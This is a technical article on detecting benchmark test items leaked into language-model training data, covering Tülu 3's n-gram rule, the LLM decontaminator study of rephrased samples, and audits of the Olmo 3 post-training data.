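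The same script can also delete the matching training records, but it may miss some because Elasticsearch returns only 100 results per search by default. This limit hardly affects the contamination rate, since one good match is enough to count a test item as contaminated, but deletion requires finding every match. When cleaning a dataset, the documentation recommends raising the limit, for example to 10,000, then searching again to see what remains.

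### One changed word and two changed words

Suppose a dataset contains a 20-token test question with a few tokens replaced. The replacements split the question into shorter runs of unchanged tokens. Every token in a run of eight or more counts, because it belongs to an 8-gram shared with the original, while tokens in shorter runs don't count.

| Positions changed | Lengths of unchanged runs | Tokens matched | Coverage | Result |
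| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20 | 20 | 100% | overlap |
| 10 | 9, 10 | 19 | 95% | overlap |
| 8 | 7, 12 | 12 | 60% | overlap |
| 5 and 14 | 4, 8, 6 | 8 | 40% | clean |
| 8 and 16 | 7, 7, 4 | 0 | 0% | clean |

If a 20-token question has one change at position 10, only the changed token is unmatched, and no single change can bring coverage below 60%. But changes at positions 8 and 16 leave no shared 8-gram, so the question passes as clean although 18 of its 20 tokens are the same. Of the 190 possible pairs of positions, 64, or about a third, bring coverage down to 50% or less.

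Short questions are even easier to miss. The two Texas questions from the section on near-duplicates have ten words each and differ only in the fourth. The unchanged runs are three and six words long, too short to contain an 8-gram, so the coverage is zero. A test question with fewer than eight tokens has no 8-grams and can never match, even if the dataset contains it verbatim.

The rule catches edited copies of longer questions more reliably. Changing 12 loaves to 15 in the baker's question leaves 19 of its 23 words in one unbroken run, a coverage of 83%, so the rule flags the 15-loaf question as a copy even though its answer is different.

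### Why the team chose n-grams

The Tülu 3 team also tried full-string matching and embedding matching, but found n-gram matching the most useful. A full-string match fails if even one character differs. Embeddings can in principle find paraphrases, but the team had trouble distinguishing them from different questions of the same type. Doing so would have required a cosine similarity threshold that separated the two. The training data contain many questions of the same type as those in benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition problems.

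N-gram matching also caught maths problems that differed from a test question only in their numbers, which the Tülu 3 team counted as a benefit. Cheng and colleagues avoided n-gram matching when they built Guru because it catches such problems, but they were removing repetition within the training data, where a wrong match removes a useful problem. The Tülu 3 team was protecting test scores, and a model that has practised on a test question with one number changed has an advantage over models that haven't. It is debatable whether this should be called contamination, since the model still has to do the new calculation.

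Tülu 3 requires more than half of the tokens to match so that stock phrases are ignored. *SRPO* (2026), which presents a training method for long reasoning problems, reports an audit of the OpenThoughts3 data without this requirement. The audit flagged every 8-gram the data shared with a benchmark and found three in MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems. All three were common mathematical wording like "find the value of x such that". In a 40-token problem, one such 8-gram covers 20% of the tokens, well under the Tülu 3 threshold.

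Nobody has shown that 50% is the right threshold. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project on selecting pretraining data, considered thresholds of 20% and 80% for a similar token measure and concluded that 20% might produce many false matches and 80% might miss contaminated items. The Tülu 3 threshold is a sensible but arbitrary choice halfway between the two.

### From Evol CodeAlpaca to LMSYS-Chat-1M

The search found heavy overlap with benchmarks in datasets for programming, maths and general chat. The table below shows four of the largest overlaps. The counts are based on the size of each benchmark: 164 problems in HumanEval, 5,000 in the MATH test set and 805 prompts in AlpacaEval.

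| Dataset | Benchmark | Share of benchmark items that overlap | Approximate number of items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evol CodeAlpaca | HumanEval | 70.7% | 116 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | AlpacaEval | 46.5% | 374 |
| Daring-Anteater | MATH | 30.7% | 1,535 |
| NuminaMath-TIR | MATH | 18.2% | 910 |

These percentages are shares of the benchmark, not of the dataset, and the two can differ greatly. To clean Evol CodeAlpaca of HumanEval problems, the team had to remove only 3.5% of its records. HumanEval is so small that a few thousand records can cover most of it. A reader of 100 random records would have come across three or four matches and probably wouldn't have recognised them.

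The team removed 3.5% of the records and kept 107,276, so it deleted roughly 3,900, or about 34 for each HumanEval problem that overlapped. The dataset's name suggests that it was built with Evol-Instruct, which could explain why there were so many. *Optimsyn* (2026), a paper on generating training data, describes this method as repeatedly rewriting a starting instruction to make it harder or broader. If a rewrite keeps the original task and adds a requirement, more than half of the original tokens can survive in long runs. A HumanEval problem used as a starting instruction could therefore have produced dozens of rewritten versions. Some of the matches may also come from wording that programming exercises commonly share.

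The same calculation for NuminaMath-TIR gives about 8,200 deleted records for 910 test problems, or about nine per problem. A curated dataset is unlikely to contain nine verbatim copies of each problem. Many of the deleted records were more likely variants with different numbers, so the 18.2% probably overstates how many MATH questions the dataset contained word for word.

### Test questions in chat logs

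LMSYS-Chat-1M is a log of a million conversations between members of the public and various chatbots. It overlaps with nearly half of AlpacaEval, even though nobody compiled it from benchmarks.

People often test chatbots with benchmark questions, which are easy to find. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) points out that test designers usually publish their tests on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, while model developers choose their training data separately and often keep them private. If a chatbot's operator later releases its conversations, a benchmark question that someone pasted into the chat appears in the data as what looks like a genuine user request. Any text the user added, such as "Answer carefully" or a complaint about the last reply, doesn't lower the coverage.

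Overlap can also arise because benchmark designers often use material that is already public. AlpacaEval's prompts are meant to resemble what people ask chatbots, and some of them come from earlier collections of such requests. A popular request could therefore have entered the benchmark and the log independently. The overlap rate doesn't show how a prompt ended up in both, but this makes little difference to the test score.

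Safety benchmarks have a similar problem because people trade "jailbreaks", prompts designed to make a chatbot ignore its restrictions, and researchers collect them for safety tests. The Tülu 3 team removed 5.4% of the GPT-4 conversations in WildChat because they overlapped with its safety benchmarks. It also removed 1.1% of WildGuardMix and 0.7% of WildJailbreak, two datasets made to teach models about harmful requests.

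Finding this kind of leak requires searching the text for test questions, because tracing a dataset's ancestors would not reveal it. In a lineage graph like the one by Li and colleagues, a chat log looks like a source with no ancestors, since its creators can truthfully document that real users wrote the prompts. OpenHermes 2.5 includes conversations from two collections of chat logs, ShareGPT and Chatbot Arena.

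Builders are still reluctant to leave out chat logs. When the Tülu 3 team removed WildChat from the training data, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 12.4 to 7.5, and most of its other scores fell slightly. Leaked prompts could account for part of the benefit of a chat log, but WildChat was not among the datasets the team listed as needing cleaning for AlpacaEval.

### Dropping a dataset or dropping its matching records

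The team divided its benchmarks into a development suite, which guided decisions while it built the models, and an unseen suite, which it kept for the end. If a dataset was contaminated with an unseen benchmark, the team dropped the whole dataset. This stricter treatment makes sense because the unseen suite was meant to test whether the training recipe worked on tasks that had not guided it.

For the development suite, the team dropped a contaminated dataset if the model did about as well without it. If the model did significantly worse, the team kept the dataset and deleted only the records that matched a test item, as it did with Evol CodeAlpaca and NuminaMath-TIR. The final mix includes neither Daring-Anteater nor LMSYS-Chat-1M.

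A dataset full of test questions can raise a model's score on that test even if it teaches nothing else, so the model will do worse without it. The datasets whose leaks help most are therefore among the most likely to pass the performance check. Deleting the matching records should remove most of the false gain, but any reworded test questions that the search missed stay in the training data. A safer check would compare the models on benchmarks that did not overlap with the dataset.

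The Tülu 3 team also reduced the risk of contamination from UltraFeedback, in which Li and colleagues later found 99.27% of the questions in TruthfulQA. The team took only a cleaned subset of 41,635 prompts and used it for preference tuning, not for supervised fine-tuning.

Several rounds of decontamination lowered the scores slightly, perhaps because the earlier scores had been inflated or because the deleted records had been useful practice. The team's comparison can't separate these effects, because each round changed both at once. The drops were small compared with those from removing all the data for a skill. Without any of its maths data, the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 31.5 to 23.5 on MATH and from 76.2 to 64.1 on GSM8K. The final version scored 86.2 on HumanEval, so a high score was possible without the 3,900 deleted records, but it is unknown how much of that score came from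 rewritten HumanEval problems that the search missed.

Ai2 released the five cleaned datasets under new names. A builder who merges Evol CodeAlpaca under its original name may therefore reintroduce the HumanEval problems, and merging both versions undoes the cleaning.

### What the thresholds let through

The 2% threshold allows a fair number of verbatim test questions to remain. A dataset can overlap with 3 HumanEval problems, 16 AlpacaEval prompts or 100 MATH problems and still count as clean, so the team deletes nothing from it. A dataset with 101 MATH problems counts as contaminated, and the team either drops it or removes all 101, which may leave it with fewer test questions than a dataset that counted as clean.

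The possible effect on a score is modest for a single dataset. Take a model that can solve 31.5% of MATH without help, and suppose that 2% of the questions leak and it answers all of those from memory. If the leaked questions are typical, its score rises by

2% × (1 − 0.315) ≈ 1.4 percentage points.

On GSM8K, the score of a model that can solve 76.2% of the questions would rise by about 0.5 points. A rise this small couldn't explain a large lead, but it could reverse the order of two models with nearly equal scores.

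However, the 2% threshold applies to each dataset separately, so ten datasets that each contained a different 2% of MATH would all pass, even though together they would contain 20% of it. The real total is probably far lower because public datasets tend to include questions copied from one another. Running the search again on the merged corpus would show whether the total exceeds 2%.

The matching rule causes the other gaps. Besides short questions and questions with two or more well-placed changes, it misses translations and thorough paraphrases, which share few 8-grams with the original. It also misses test questions that appear in the answers, which the search doesn't cover. For example, if a user asks for ten practice problems and the chatbot recites some from GSM8K, the model trains on the text of those problems.

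The search can also produce false matches. Some benchmarks put a short question after a long passage. If a training prompt contains the same passage with a different question, the passage alone can push the coverage above 50%. Losing one training example this way is usually acceptable, but the false match also inflates the published contamination rate.

A text search would not flag data that imitate a benchmark without copying it. To train the model to follow precise instructions, such as "answer in exactly three paragraphs", the team had GPT-4o write 29,980 prompts covering 25 types of constraint taken from IFEval, a benchmark of such instructions. Leaving out all the Persona data, which included these prompts, lowered the IFEval score from 72.8 to 53.6, by far the largest change in that experiment. The prompts are not contamination under the usual definition, since they teach a skill and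 don't repeat test items. But a user who reads 72.8 as a measure of how well the model follows instructions in general should know that its training covered the kinds of instruction on the test.

### Later users of the data, the toolkit and the rule

Other models also used the Tülu 3 mix. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), Ai2's report on its OLMo 2 models, describes a fine-tuning mix of 939,104 prompts for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. That is 240 fewer than in Tülu 3, whose mix had 240 records made by repeating 24 prompts with hand-written answers. The OLMo 2 developers tried removing the multilingual data as well, but the average score fell by about half a point. Barbero and colleagues later extracted records from the OLMo 2 mix. OLMo 2 inherited the results of the Tülu 3 search along with the prompts, and its main benchmarks were the same except that they left out programming.

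A corpus that one team has cleaned can still overlap with another team's benchmarks. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open multimodal models, compared 7,125 OpenAssistant conversations from the OLMo 2 mix with its own benchmarks and removed another 97 (1.36%).

Other projects have also used the method. *Optimsyn* used the Ai2 toolkit to compare its test sets with the validation examples it used to judge the value of training data. It searched by full-text matching, 5-grams with a threshold of 30%, and embeddings with a threshold of 0.85, and no contamination score was above 0.009. The looser n-gram setting catches some edited questions that the Tülu 3 rule misses. If the tokens at positions 8 and 16 of a 20-token question are changed, two unchanged runs of seven tokens remain. Both are long enough to contain 5-grams but not 8-grams, so the coverage is 70% instead of zero. This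 setting also produces more accidental matches, because five-word phrases recur far more often than eight-word ones.

The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), on a model for computer security, applies the same 8-gram test with a threshold of more than 50% of tokens, then adds an embedding search. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares user turns by 8-grams and 13-grams, and also uses embeddings and an LLM judge.

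A small change in the formula can matter more than the choice of threshold. For the Rufus-Air corpus, Chang and colleagues took about 20 evenly spaced eight-word phrases from each benchmark item and deleted a training record if it contained at least half of them. They searched every turn, including the answers, which closes one of the gaps in the Tülu 3 method. But they counted matching phrases, whereas the Tülu 3 team counted matching tokens. A 20-word question has only 13 eight-word phrases, and changing the tenth word breaks eight of them. The remaining five are 38% of the total, so the record stays in the corpus, even though its coverage under the Tülu 3 rule is 95%. For questions of 23 words or more, changing a single word is no longer enough to keep the record in the corpus.

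Ai2 has since written a new tool called decon. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how it checks n-grams at regular intervals in each training document and, when one matches a benchmark, extends the match in both directions. The first version failed on two reading-comprehension benchmarks, on SQuAD v2 because of a preprocessing error and on DROP because each item is a short question about a passage.

*Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic models, used decon with 8-grams. The developers counted tokens with their own tokenizer, which splits an average Arabic word into 1.86 tokens, so an 8-gram covers about four words. With one widely used tokenizer, which produces 4.17 tokens per word, an 8-gram would have covered less than two words, and ordinary phrases would have matched constantly. The developers also standardised variant spellings in both the benchmarks and the training text before the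 search, because an optional accent or a different form of a letter would otherwise have prevented a match.

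## Rephrased test questions: the 2023 LLM decontaminator study

Yang, Chiang and colleagues published *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* in November 2023, a year before Ai2 published its search for Tülu 3. They trained small models on reworded and translated test questions, and the best of these models scored about as high as GPT-4. A word-matching search would not have flagged the training data. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, but many developers still search for contamination by matching words.

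### Rewriting a test so that word matching misses it

Yang and colleagues rewrote three benchmarks: GSM8K, HumanEval and MMLU, which has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The procedure had three steps:

1. A language model such as GPT-4 rewrites a test item without changing its meaning.
2. A program checks whether a standard method, such as n-gram overlap, still matches the new version to the original.
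3. If it does, the language model tries again. After a set number of failures, the program drops the item.

One GSM8K problem asks how much Janet earns from her ducks' eggs. In the rewritten version, the ducks "produce 16 eggs each day" instead of laying 16 per day, and Janet eats three for "her morning meal" instead of breakfast. The numbers and the answer stay the same. The two versions share no run of more than four words, so the coverage under the Tülu 3 rule is zero.

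For MMLU, the researchers made one version with only the questions reworded and another with the answer options reworded too. They also translated both into Chinese. For HumanEval, they asked the language model for new variable names, comments and examples, and a different algorithm where possible. The model could also add commands that do nothing, to break up matching text. Separately, they translated the Python programs into C, JavaScript, Rust, Go and Java.

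They then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 on the MMLU and GSM8K items, and Meta's programming model, CodeLlama, on the HumanEval items. The table gives the percentage of the original test items that each model answered correctly.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning data | 7B model | 13B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | None | 45.3 | 54.8 |
| MMLU | Original test items | 100 | 100 |
| MMLU | English, question reworded | 88.5 | 89.9 |
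| MMLU | English, question and options reworded | 82.0 | 85.9 |
| MMLU | Chinese, question translated | 91.1 | 93.7 |
| MMLU | Chinese, question and options translated | 74.3 | 80.9 |
| GSM8K | None | 14.6 | 28.7 |
| GSM8K | Original test items | 100 | 100 |
| GSM8K | Reworded English | 86.7 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval | None | 32.9 | 36.0 |
| HumanEval | Original test items | 100 | 100 |
| HumanEval | Reworded Python | 67.7 | 81.1 |
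| HumanEval | C | 45.7 | 48.2 |
| HumanEval | Five other programming languages | 59.8 | 67.1 |

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4's scores as 86.4 on MMLU, 92.0 on GSM8K and 67.0 on HumanEval. The 13B models scored within a point of GPT-4 on MMLU, even with the options reworded, and outscored it on the other two benchmarks.

Training on the original items raised every score to 100, so the other rows show how much of that gain remains when the items are rewritten. The 13B models achieved about 93% of the gain on GSM8K and about 70% on both reworded Python and fully reworded MMLU, but only 19% when the programs were in C. Models evidently learn the answer from rewritten items much better than the exact wording, which paraphrases did little to reinforce in the experiments by Shilov and colleagues.

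In the MMLU versions with only the question rewritten, the answer options stayed word for word the same, so a model could learn to recognise the right one. This probably explains why translating the question into Chinese did not lower scores. When the options were in Chinese too, scores were 13 to 17 points lower.

The experiment is a worst case because the training data consisted of the whole test in rewritten form, and the Llama 2 models went through the MMLU questions 16 times. A real corpus might contain a few dozen test items among a million other records. Yang and colleagues had no held-out items, so they couldn't measure how much of the gain came from practice with that type of question. Practice alone is unlikely to take a 13B model of that period from 28.7 to 95.3 on GSM8K, but it could account for some of the smaller gains, such as the one from C programs.

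Later studies repeated the translation test on other models. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) continued pretraining two multilingual models on translated test sets, including MMLU's. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) trained four open-weight models on increasing amounts of Arabic benchmark data, and all four improved on the English MMLU.

### Retrieval followed by an LLM judge

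Yang and colleagues found that no single similarity threshold suited all of MMLU when they searched with embeddings alone. A threshold of 0.8 might work for abstract algebra but would miss many reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 would flag many unrelated algebra questions because algebra questions all resemble one another.

Their detector, which they call the LLM decontaminator, avoids the threshold:

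1. Compute an embedding for every test item and every training record.
2. For each test item, retrieve the k training records with the most similar embeddings.
3. Give each of these pairs to a strong language model, such as GPT-4, and ask whether one is a rephrasing of the other.
4. Flag every pair for which the answer is "True".

The embeddings only rank the records, so it doesn't matter that typical similarities differ between subjects. The LLM judge then decides which of the top-ranked records are rephrased test questions and which are merely similar.

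For M training records and N test items, the method needs M + N embeddings, MN comparisons between them that each take little compute, and kN calls to the judge, so the number of judge calls doesn't grow with the corpus. The published code, lm-sys' *llm-decontaminator* (2023), includes an example run that checks CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming instructions, against HumanEval with k = 1. This takes 164 judge calls, whereas judging every pair would take about 3.3 million. Yang and colleagues call the amount of computing moderate but give no running times or prices.

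A small k is enough to estimate how much of a benchmark has leaked, but not to clean a corpus. With k = 1, the detector finds at most one copy of each test item per pass. Ai2 deleted about 34 records from Evol CodeAlpaca for each overlapping HumanEval problem, and a single such pass would have missed nearly all of them.

To test the detector, Yang and colleagues built sets of 200 pairs. Half of the pairs matched a test item with its rewritten version, and the other half were random. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of true pairs it finds with the share of its matches that are correct. F1 is 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for random guessing. The MMLU columns show the range over three subjects.

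| Method | MMLU, reworded English | MMLU, Chinese | HumanEval, reworded Python | HumanEval, C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared 10-gram | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embedding threshold (Multi-QA BERT) | 0.805–0.985 | 0–0.179 | 0.938 | 0.774 |
| Embedding threshold (multilingual BERT) | 0.111–0.985 | 0.939–1 | not tested | not tested |
| LLM decontaminator | 0.940–0.970 | 0.950–0.990 | 0.995 | 0.974 |

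The zeros for 10-grams were inevitable because the rewriting procedure rejected versions that n-gram overlap could detect. They show that a paraphrase can escape the search, but not how often paraphrases in real datasets do.

The test was also easy for the judge, because two random questions are usually easy to tell apart. Yang and colleagues report that it produced no false positives, in which case an F1 of 0.940 means it missed about 11 of 100 rewritten questions. In real use, the judge compares each test item with the closest training records, many of which are different problems of the same type. The F1 scores are weak evidence of how often it wrongly flags those.

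### CodeAlpaca and ten other datasets

Yang and colleagues then searched real training data, using GPT-4 as the judge. The percentages are shares of the benchmark.

| Dataset | Benchmark | Items flagged | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Stack (4 GB subset) | HumanEval | 31 | 18.9% |
| StarCoder-Data (2.4 GB subset) | HumanEval | 26 | 15.9% |
| CodeExercise-Python | HumanEval | 26 | 15.9% |
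| CodeAlpaca | HumanEval | 21 | 12.8% |
| RedPajama (16 GB subset) | HumanEval | 14 | 8.5% |
| Evol-Instruct-Code | HumanEval | 13 | 7.9% |
| Rosetta Code | HumanEval | 4 | 2.4% |
| MathInstruct | MATH | 769 | 15.4% |
| MATH training portion | MATH | 79 | 1.6% |
| FLAN (chain-of-thought part) | MMLU | 76 | 0.5% |
| WizardLM-Evol-Instruct | MMLU | 75 | 0.5% |

The Stack, StarCoder-Data and RedPajama are pretraining sets, and most of the others are instruction datasets. Ai2's 70.7% figure is for Evol CodeAlpaca, which is a different dataset from Evol-Instruct-Code.

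One of the 21 flagged items in CodeAlpaca is a task to write code that sums the numbers from 1 to n. HumanEval contains the same task, but its solution is one line, while CodeAlpaca's uses a loop.

Many of the examples that Yang and colleagues call "rephrased samples" are not rephrased. Each of their four MathInstruct examples repeats a MATH test question word for word and adds a request such as "Please write a program to solve it." The Tülu 3 rule would catch all but the shortest of these copies. The example from The Stack is also a verbatim copy, and the one from StarCoder-Data is nearly verbatim, with a short remark inserted into the task description. As Yang and colleagues point out in a blog post, StarCoder's developers had removed files that contained HumanEval's task descriptions or solutions, but this altered copy remained. High rates in this table therefore do not always show that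 n-gram matching fails.

The MATH training set contains rephrased versions of some test questions. For example, a test question asks how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, and a training question asks how many positive three-digit numbers are divisible by 11. Even a developer who trains only on the training set therefore teaches the model some test answers.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) looked for semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data. Some developers, including those of Nemotron 3.5, now use LLM judges in their own pipelines.

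### Test questions that nobody copied in

OpenAI's text-davinci-003 wrote the CodeAlpaca records. According to the dataset's documentation, Chaudhary's *Code Alpaca* (2023), the builders gave the model example programming tasks and had it generate new ones using the Self-Instruct method. All 20,000 instructions are different, so exact deduplication would remove none of them.

A test question can get into such a dataset in three main ways. First, the model may have seen it in pretraining and reproduced it. Matton, Sherborne and colleagues searched GitHub for every HumanEval prompt and found at least 43 hits for each (*On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, 2024). The *GPT-4 Technical Report* states that 25% of HumanEval was in GPT-4's training data. Matton and colleagues also gave a commercial system partial HumanEval prompts that left the task ambiguous, and it produced exactly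 the reference solution. Barbero and colleagues extracted training records from OLMo 2, showing that a model can generate such material without being asked for it.

A builder may also put benchmark questions into the generating prompt as examples, and the model may then return variations on them. Or the model may produce a benchmark question by chance. Matton and colleagues point out that there is a limited number of short, self-contained programming tasks like those used in job interviews, and a dataset of a hundred thousand could cover most of them.

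As with chat logs, tracing the dataset's sources would not reveal a test question that the generating model had reproduced from memory or written by chance. A matching question also doesn't show whether the model reproduced it or arrived at it independently. Summing the numbers from 1 to n is a standard beginners' exercise, and text-davinci-003 could have written it without having been trained on HumanEval.

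### Whether a match is a leak

The rate of contamination depends on what the judge counts as the same problem. The judge prompt in *Genetic Instruct* (2024), a paper on generating programming instructions, counts two problems as the same if they are "very similar" and produce the same answer. Under that rule, the 12-loaf and 15-loaf versions of the baker's question are different problems, but under the Tülu 3 rule they match. Yang and colleagues found similar pairs in GSM8K, such as a training problem and a test problem that differ mainly in names and ages, and left open whether to call them contamination.

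Some of their published matches could easily be coincidences. The example from Evol-Instruct-Code is a function for Fibonacci numbers, a common exercise in introductions to programming. In WizardLM-Evol-Instruct, they flagged a request to define "nuclear family" because MMLU has a multiple-choice question on the term. Knowing the definition is enough to answer the question, but dictionaries also contain it. Coincidence seems less likely for a match between CodeExercise-Python and HumanEval, which both include the unusual task of summing the character codes of a string's uppercase letters. Yang and colleagues don't report a human check of the flagged pairs, so it is unclear how many of the 21 in CodeAlpaca are coincidences.

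Easy problems are the most likely to have lookalikes, so a model may do well on problems with lookalikes simply because they are easy. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, could examine this because they had trained phi-1, a small programming model, on about 880,000 exercises written by GPT-3.5. A 13-gram search of the exercises matched four HumanEval problems, all false positives. But when they compared embeddings and code structure, they found close lookalikes for 71 of the 164 problems. They removed about 42,500 exercises, retrained the model, and compared both versions with StarCoder, which had never trained on the exercises.

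| HumanEval problems | phi-1 | phi-1 without the lookalikes | StarCoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 71 with a lookalike | 81.7% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
| 93 without | 26.9% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| All 164 | 50.6% | 50.6% | 41.5% |

StarCoder solved the problems with lookalikes at twice the rate of the others, so those problems were probably easier. Without the lookalikes in its training data, phi-1 solved five fewer of those problems but five more of the others, so its total didn't change. Using a looser definition of a lookalike removed 354,000 exercises and lowered the total to 45.1%, still above StarCoder's. Gunasekar and colleagues conclude that contamination doesn't explain phi-1's performance, while Yang and colleagues cite the same lookalikes as a case of subtle contamination.

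StarCoder is not a clean control, however, since Yang and colleagues flagged 15.9% of HumanEval in a small part of its training data. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) made a better comparison in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*. They matched benchmark solutions to pretraining code by edit distance and program structure, without an LLM judge, and found 18.9% of HumanEval's solutions in The Stack, which the StarCoderBase models were trained on. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, these models did better on the problems whose solutions were in The Stack than on the rest. Two families of models trained on other data generally did worse on those same problems, so the problems weren't simply easier, and StarCoderBase had probably benefited from seeing the solutions.

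Builders can also test for leakage with newly written problems, since leakage shouldn't raise scores on them. Matton and colleagues wrote 161 such problems. Adding an Evol-Instruct dataset to one model's fine-tuning raised its HumanEval score by 9% but left its score on the new problems unchanged. This result is consistent with leakage, but the new problems were also harder, so the dataset may have taught skills that only help with easy problems.

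In *How Do Your Code LLMs Perform?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) instead used an n-gram search to remove suspect records from three model-generated programming datasets, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each dataset before and after the removal. Removing 3.4% of Code-Feedback lowered the HumanEval score from 64.0 to 56.7, while the score on LiveCodeBench, which keeps adding new contest problems, rose from 13.8 to 14.8. This would be expected if the model had mainly learned test answers from the deleted records. But cleaning Magicoder-Evol-Instruct lowered both scores by similar amounts, from 68.3 to 65.9 on HumanEval and from 15.3 to 13.0 on LiveCodeBench, so some of those records may have been useful training data. The cleaned Magicoder dataset still gave the best HumanEval score of all the datasets they compared, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the n-gram search missed some of the leaked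 problems.

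## Olmo 3: benchmark items found in an open post-training corpus

Outsiders can rarely check whether a developer's search for leaked test questions worked, because few developers publish their training data, though Ai2 does. Its report on Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, appeared in December 2025. Ai2 released the data for every training stage, along with the code and intermediate checkpoints. Other researchers then searched the data and found about half of a benchmark on which Ai2 had reported scores. The training data of closed models may contain similar leaks that outsiders can't find, so the discovery isn't evidence that Ai2 was unusually careless.

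### Two search methods for six training stages

Ai2 used its new tool, decon, on only two of the six stages.

| Stage | Data | Search for benchmark items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | About 6 trillion tokens | decon not used |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens of selected data | decon |
| Long-context extension | 50 or 100 billion tokens, partly from the midtraining data | decon |
| Supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning | Dolci, Ai2's post-training data | Tülu 3 rule (8-grams, 50% overlap) |

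According to *Olmo 3*, the team concentrated on midtraining because earlier studies had suggested that models memorise most strongly near the end of training.

Decon samples n-grams from each document at regular intervals. When one occurs in a benchmark, the tool counts how many neighbouring n-grams also match and removes the document if the count is above a threshold.

Sampling makes the tool fast but can cause it to miss short copies. If the tool checks one n-gram every s tokens, it is certain to hit a copied passage only if the passage has at least n + s − 1 tokens. For 13-grams checked every 13 tokens, the minimum is 25 tokens. The baker's question has 23 words, so if each word is one token, a verbatim copy contains eleven 13-grams, and the tool has an 11/13 (85%) chance of checking one of them.

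The team set the threshold after reading many of the matches. The first version of the tool failed on SQuAD v2 and DROP, so they changed it to compare questions, answers and passages separately. If a question is short or has been edited, a matching answer or passage counts as supporting evidence.

In the midtraining data, decon found whole test and validation sets as well as individual questions. Many came from Flan, whose makers had inserted benchmark items into templates. Ai2 ran midtraining with and without the contaminated documents. Removing them lowered the scores on DROP, SQuAD and a version of MATH. It made no difference on a set of LeetCode programming problems, where the model scored close to zero in both runs. All of GSM8K had leaked, yet the model did better on it without the leaked copies. Marin's developers had seen the same thing with their own open model, and Ai2 repeats their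 explanation that the copies were in a different format from the test.

The tool also removed the benchmarks' training portions, including more than 60,000 DROP examples. A model can legitimately learn a skill from those examples, so the lower scores don't measure memorisation alone.

### Searching 350 million texts

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* is the audit that found the leak. It covers all the post-training data for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without reasoning at length first: about 2 million fine-tuning examples, 260,000 preference pairs and 169,000 reinforcement-learning prompts. It also covers a 1% sample of the pretraining and midtraining data. The auditors compared these texts, about 350 million in all, with four benchmarks:

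- MBPP, from which they used 257 short Python tasks for entry-level programmers
- CodeForces, with 468 problems from programming contests
- MuSR, from which they used 250 murder mysteries, each a long story with two suspects
- ZebraLogic, with 1,000 logic puzzles

Like the LLM decontaminator, their method uses embeddings to find candidates and an LLM judge, here Gemini 3 Flash, to assess them. For each MBPP and CodeForces problem, they took up to 100 candidates from each of the five datasets, all from the most similar 0.1%. A candidate counted as a duplicate if it posed the same problem or a more general one, but not if it solved only part of the test problem.

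To check the judge, the auditors hand-labelled 23 CodeForces pairs and 20 MBPP pairs of each kind (but only one MBPP pair with nearly the same text) and had the judge classify each pair ten times. The table shows how often the judge made a mistake that would change the count.

| Hand label | CodeForces | MBPP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly the same text | 0% missed | 0% missed |
| Same problem in other words | 0% missed | 3.5% missed |
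| Training problem is more general | 30.4% missed | 16.5% missed |
| Training problem solves only part of the test problem | 4.3% wrongly counted | 5.5% wrongly counted |
| Related technique only | 0% wrongly counted | not used |
| Unrelated | 0% wrongly counted | 4.5% wrongly counted |

The auditors conclude that these errors make their estimates too low. That is reasonable for CodeForces, where the judge missed many more duplicates than it falsely reported. It is less clear for MBPP, because 4.5% is a high rate of false matches when the judge checks hundreds of candidates for each problem. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false match among 100 unrelated candidates would be 1 − 0.955¹⁰⁰, or 99%. But the 4.5% comes from only 20 pairs, so the true rate could be much lower or higher.

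### ZebraLogic puzzles in the reinforcement-learning data

A ZebraLogic puzzle describes a row of houses and gives clues such as "The person with the cat lives next to the tea drinker." The solver fills in a grid with every resident's details. EvalScope, a toolkit for testing models, reports the share of puzzles solved completely and the share of individual cells filled in correctly.

For each of the 1,000 puzzles, the auditors checked the ten most similar training texts. The reinforcement-learning set for Olmo 3 Instruct contained verbatim copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles, along with their solutions. For puzzles with grids of 4×4 or larger, the share was 70% or more. These are minimum figures because the check would have missed any copy ranked below the top ten.

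If each appeared once, 495 puzzles would make up only 0.3% of the prompts in the set. ZebraLogic isn't among the ten sources Ai2 lists for the set, so tracing the documented sources back to their origins would probably not have revealed the leak. Deduplication wouldn't have removed the puzzles.

The Tülu 3 rule should have caught the ZebraLogic puzzles, because Ai2 reported scores on that benchmark and a verbatim copy has a coverage of 100%. The failure must therefore come from how the team applied the rule or from the exceptions it added to reduce false matches, such as ignoring stock phrases. The Olmo team has since fixed the error, but anyone who merged an earlier copy of the data into another corpus may still have the puzzles.

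The leak's effect on the score is harder to determine. Olmo 3 Instruct 7B scored 18.0% on ZebraLogic after supervised fine-tuning, 28.4% after preference tuning and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. The auditors found no ZebraLogic puzzles in the preference data, so they attribute the first increase to a general improvement in reasoning. They attribute the second increase, of 4.5 points, to the leak.

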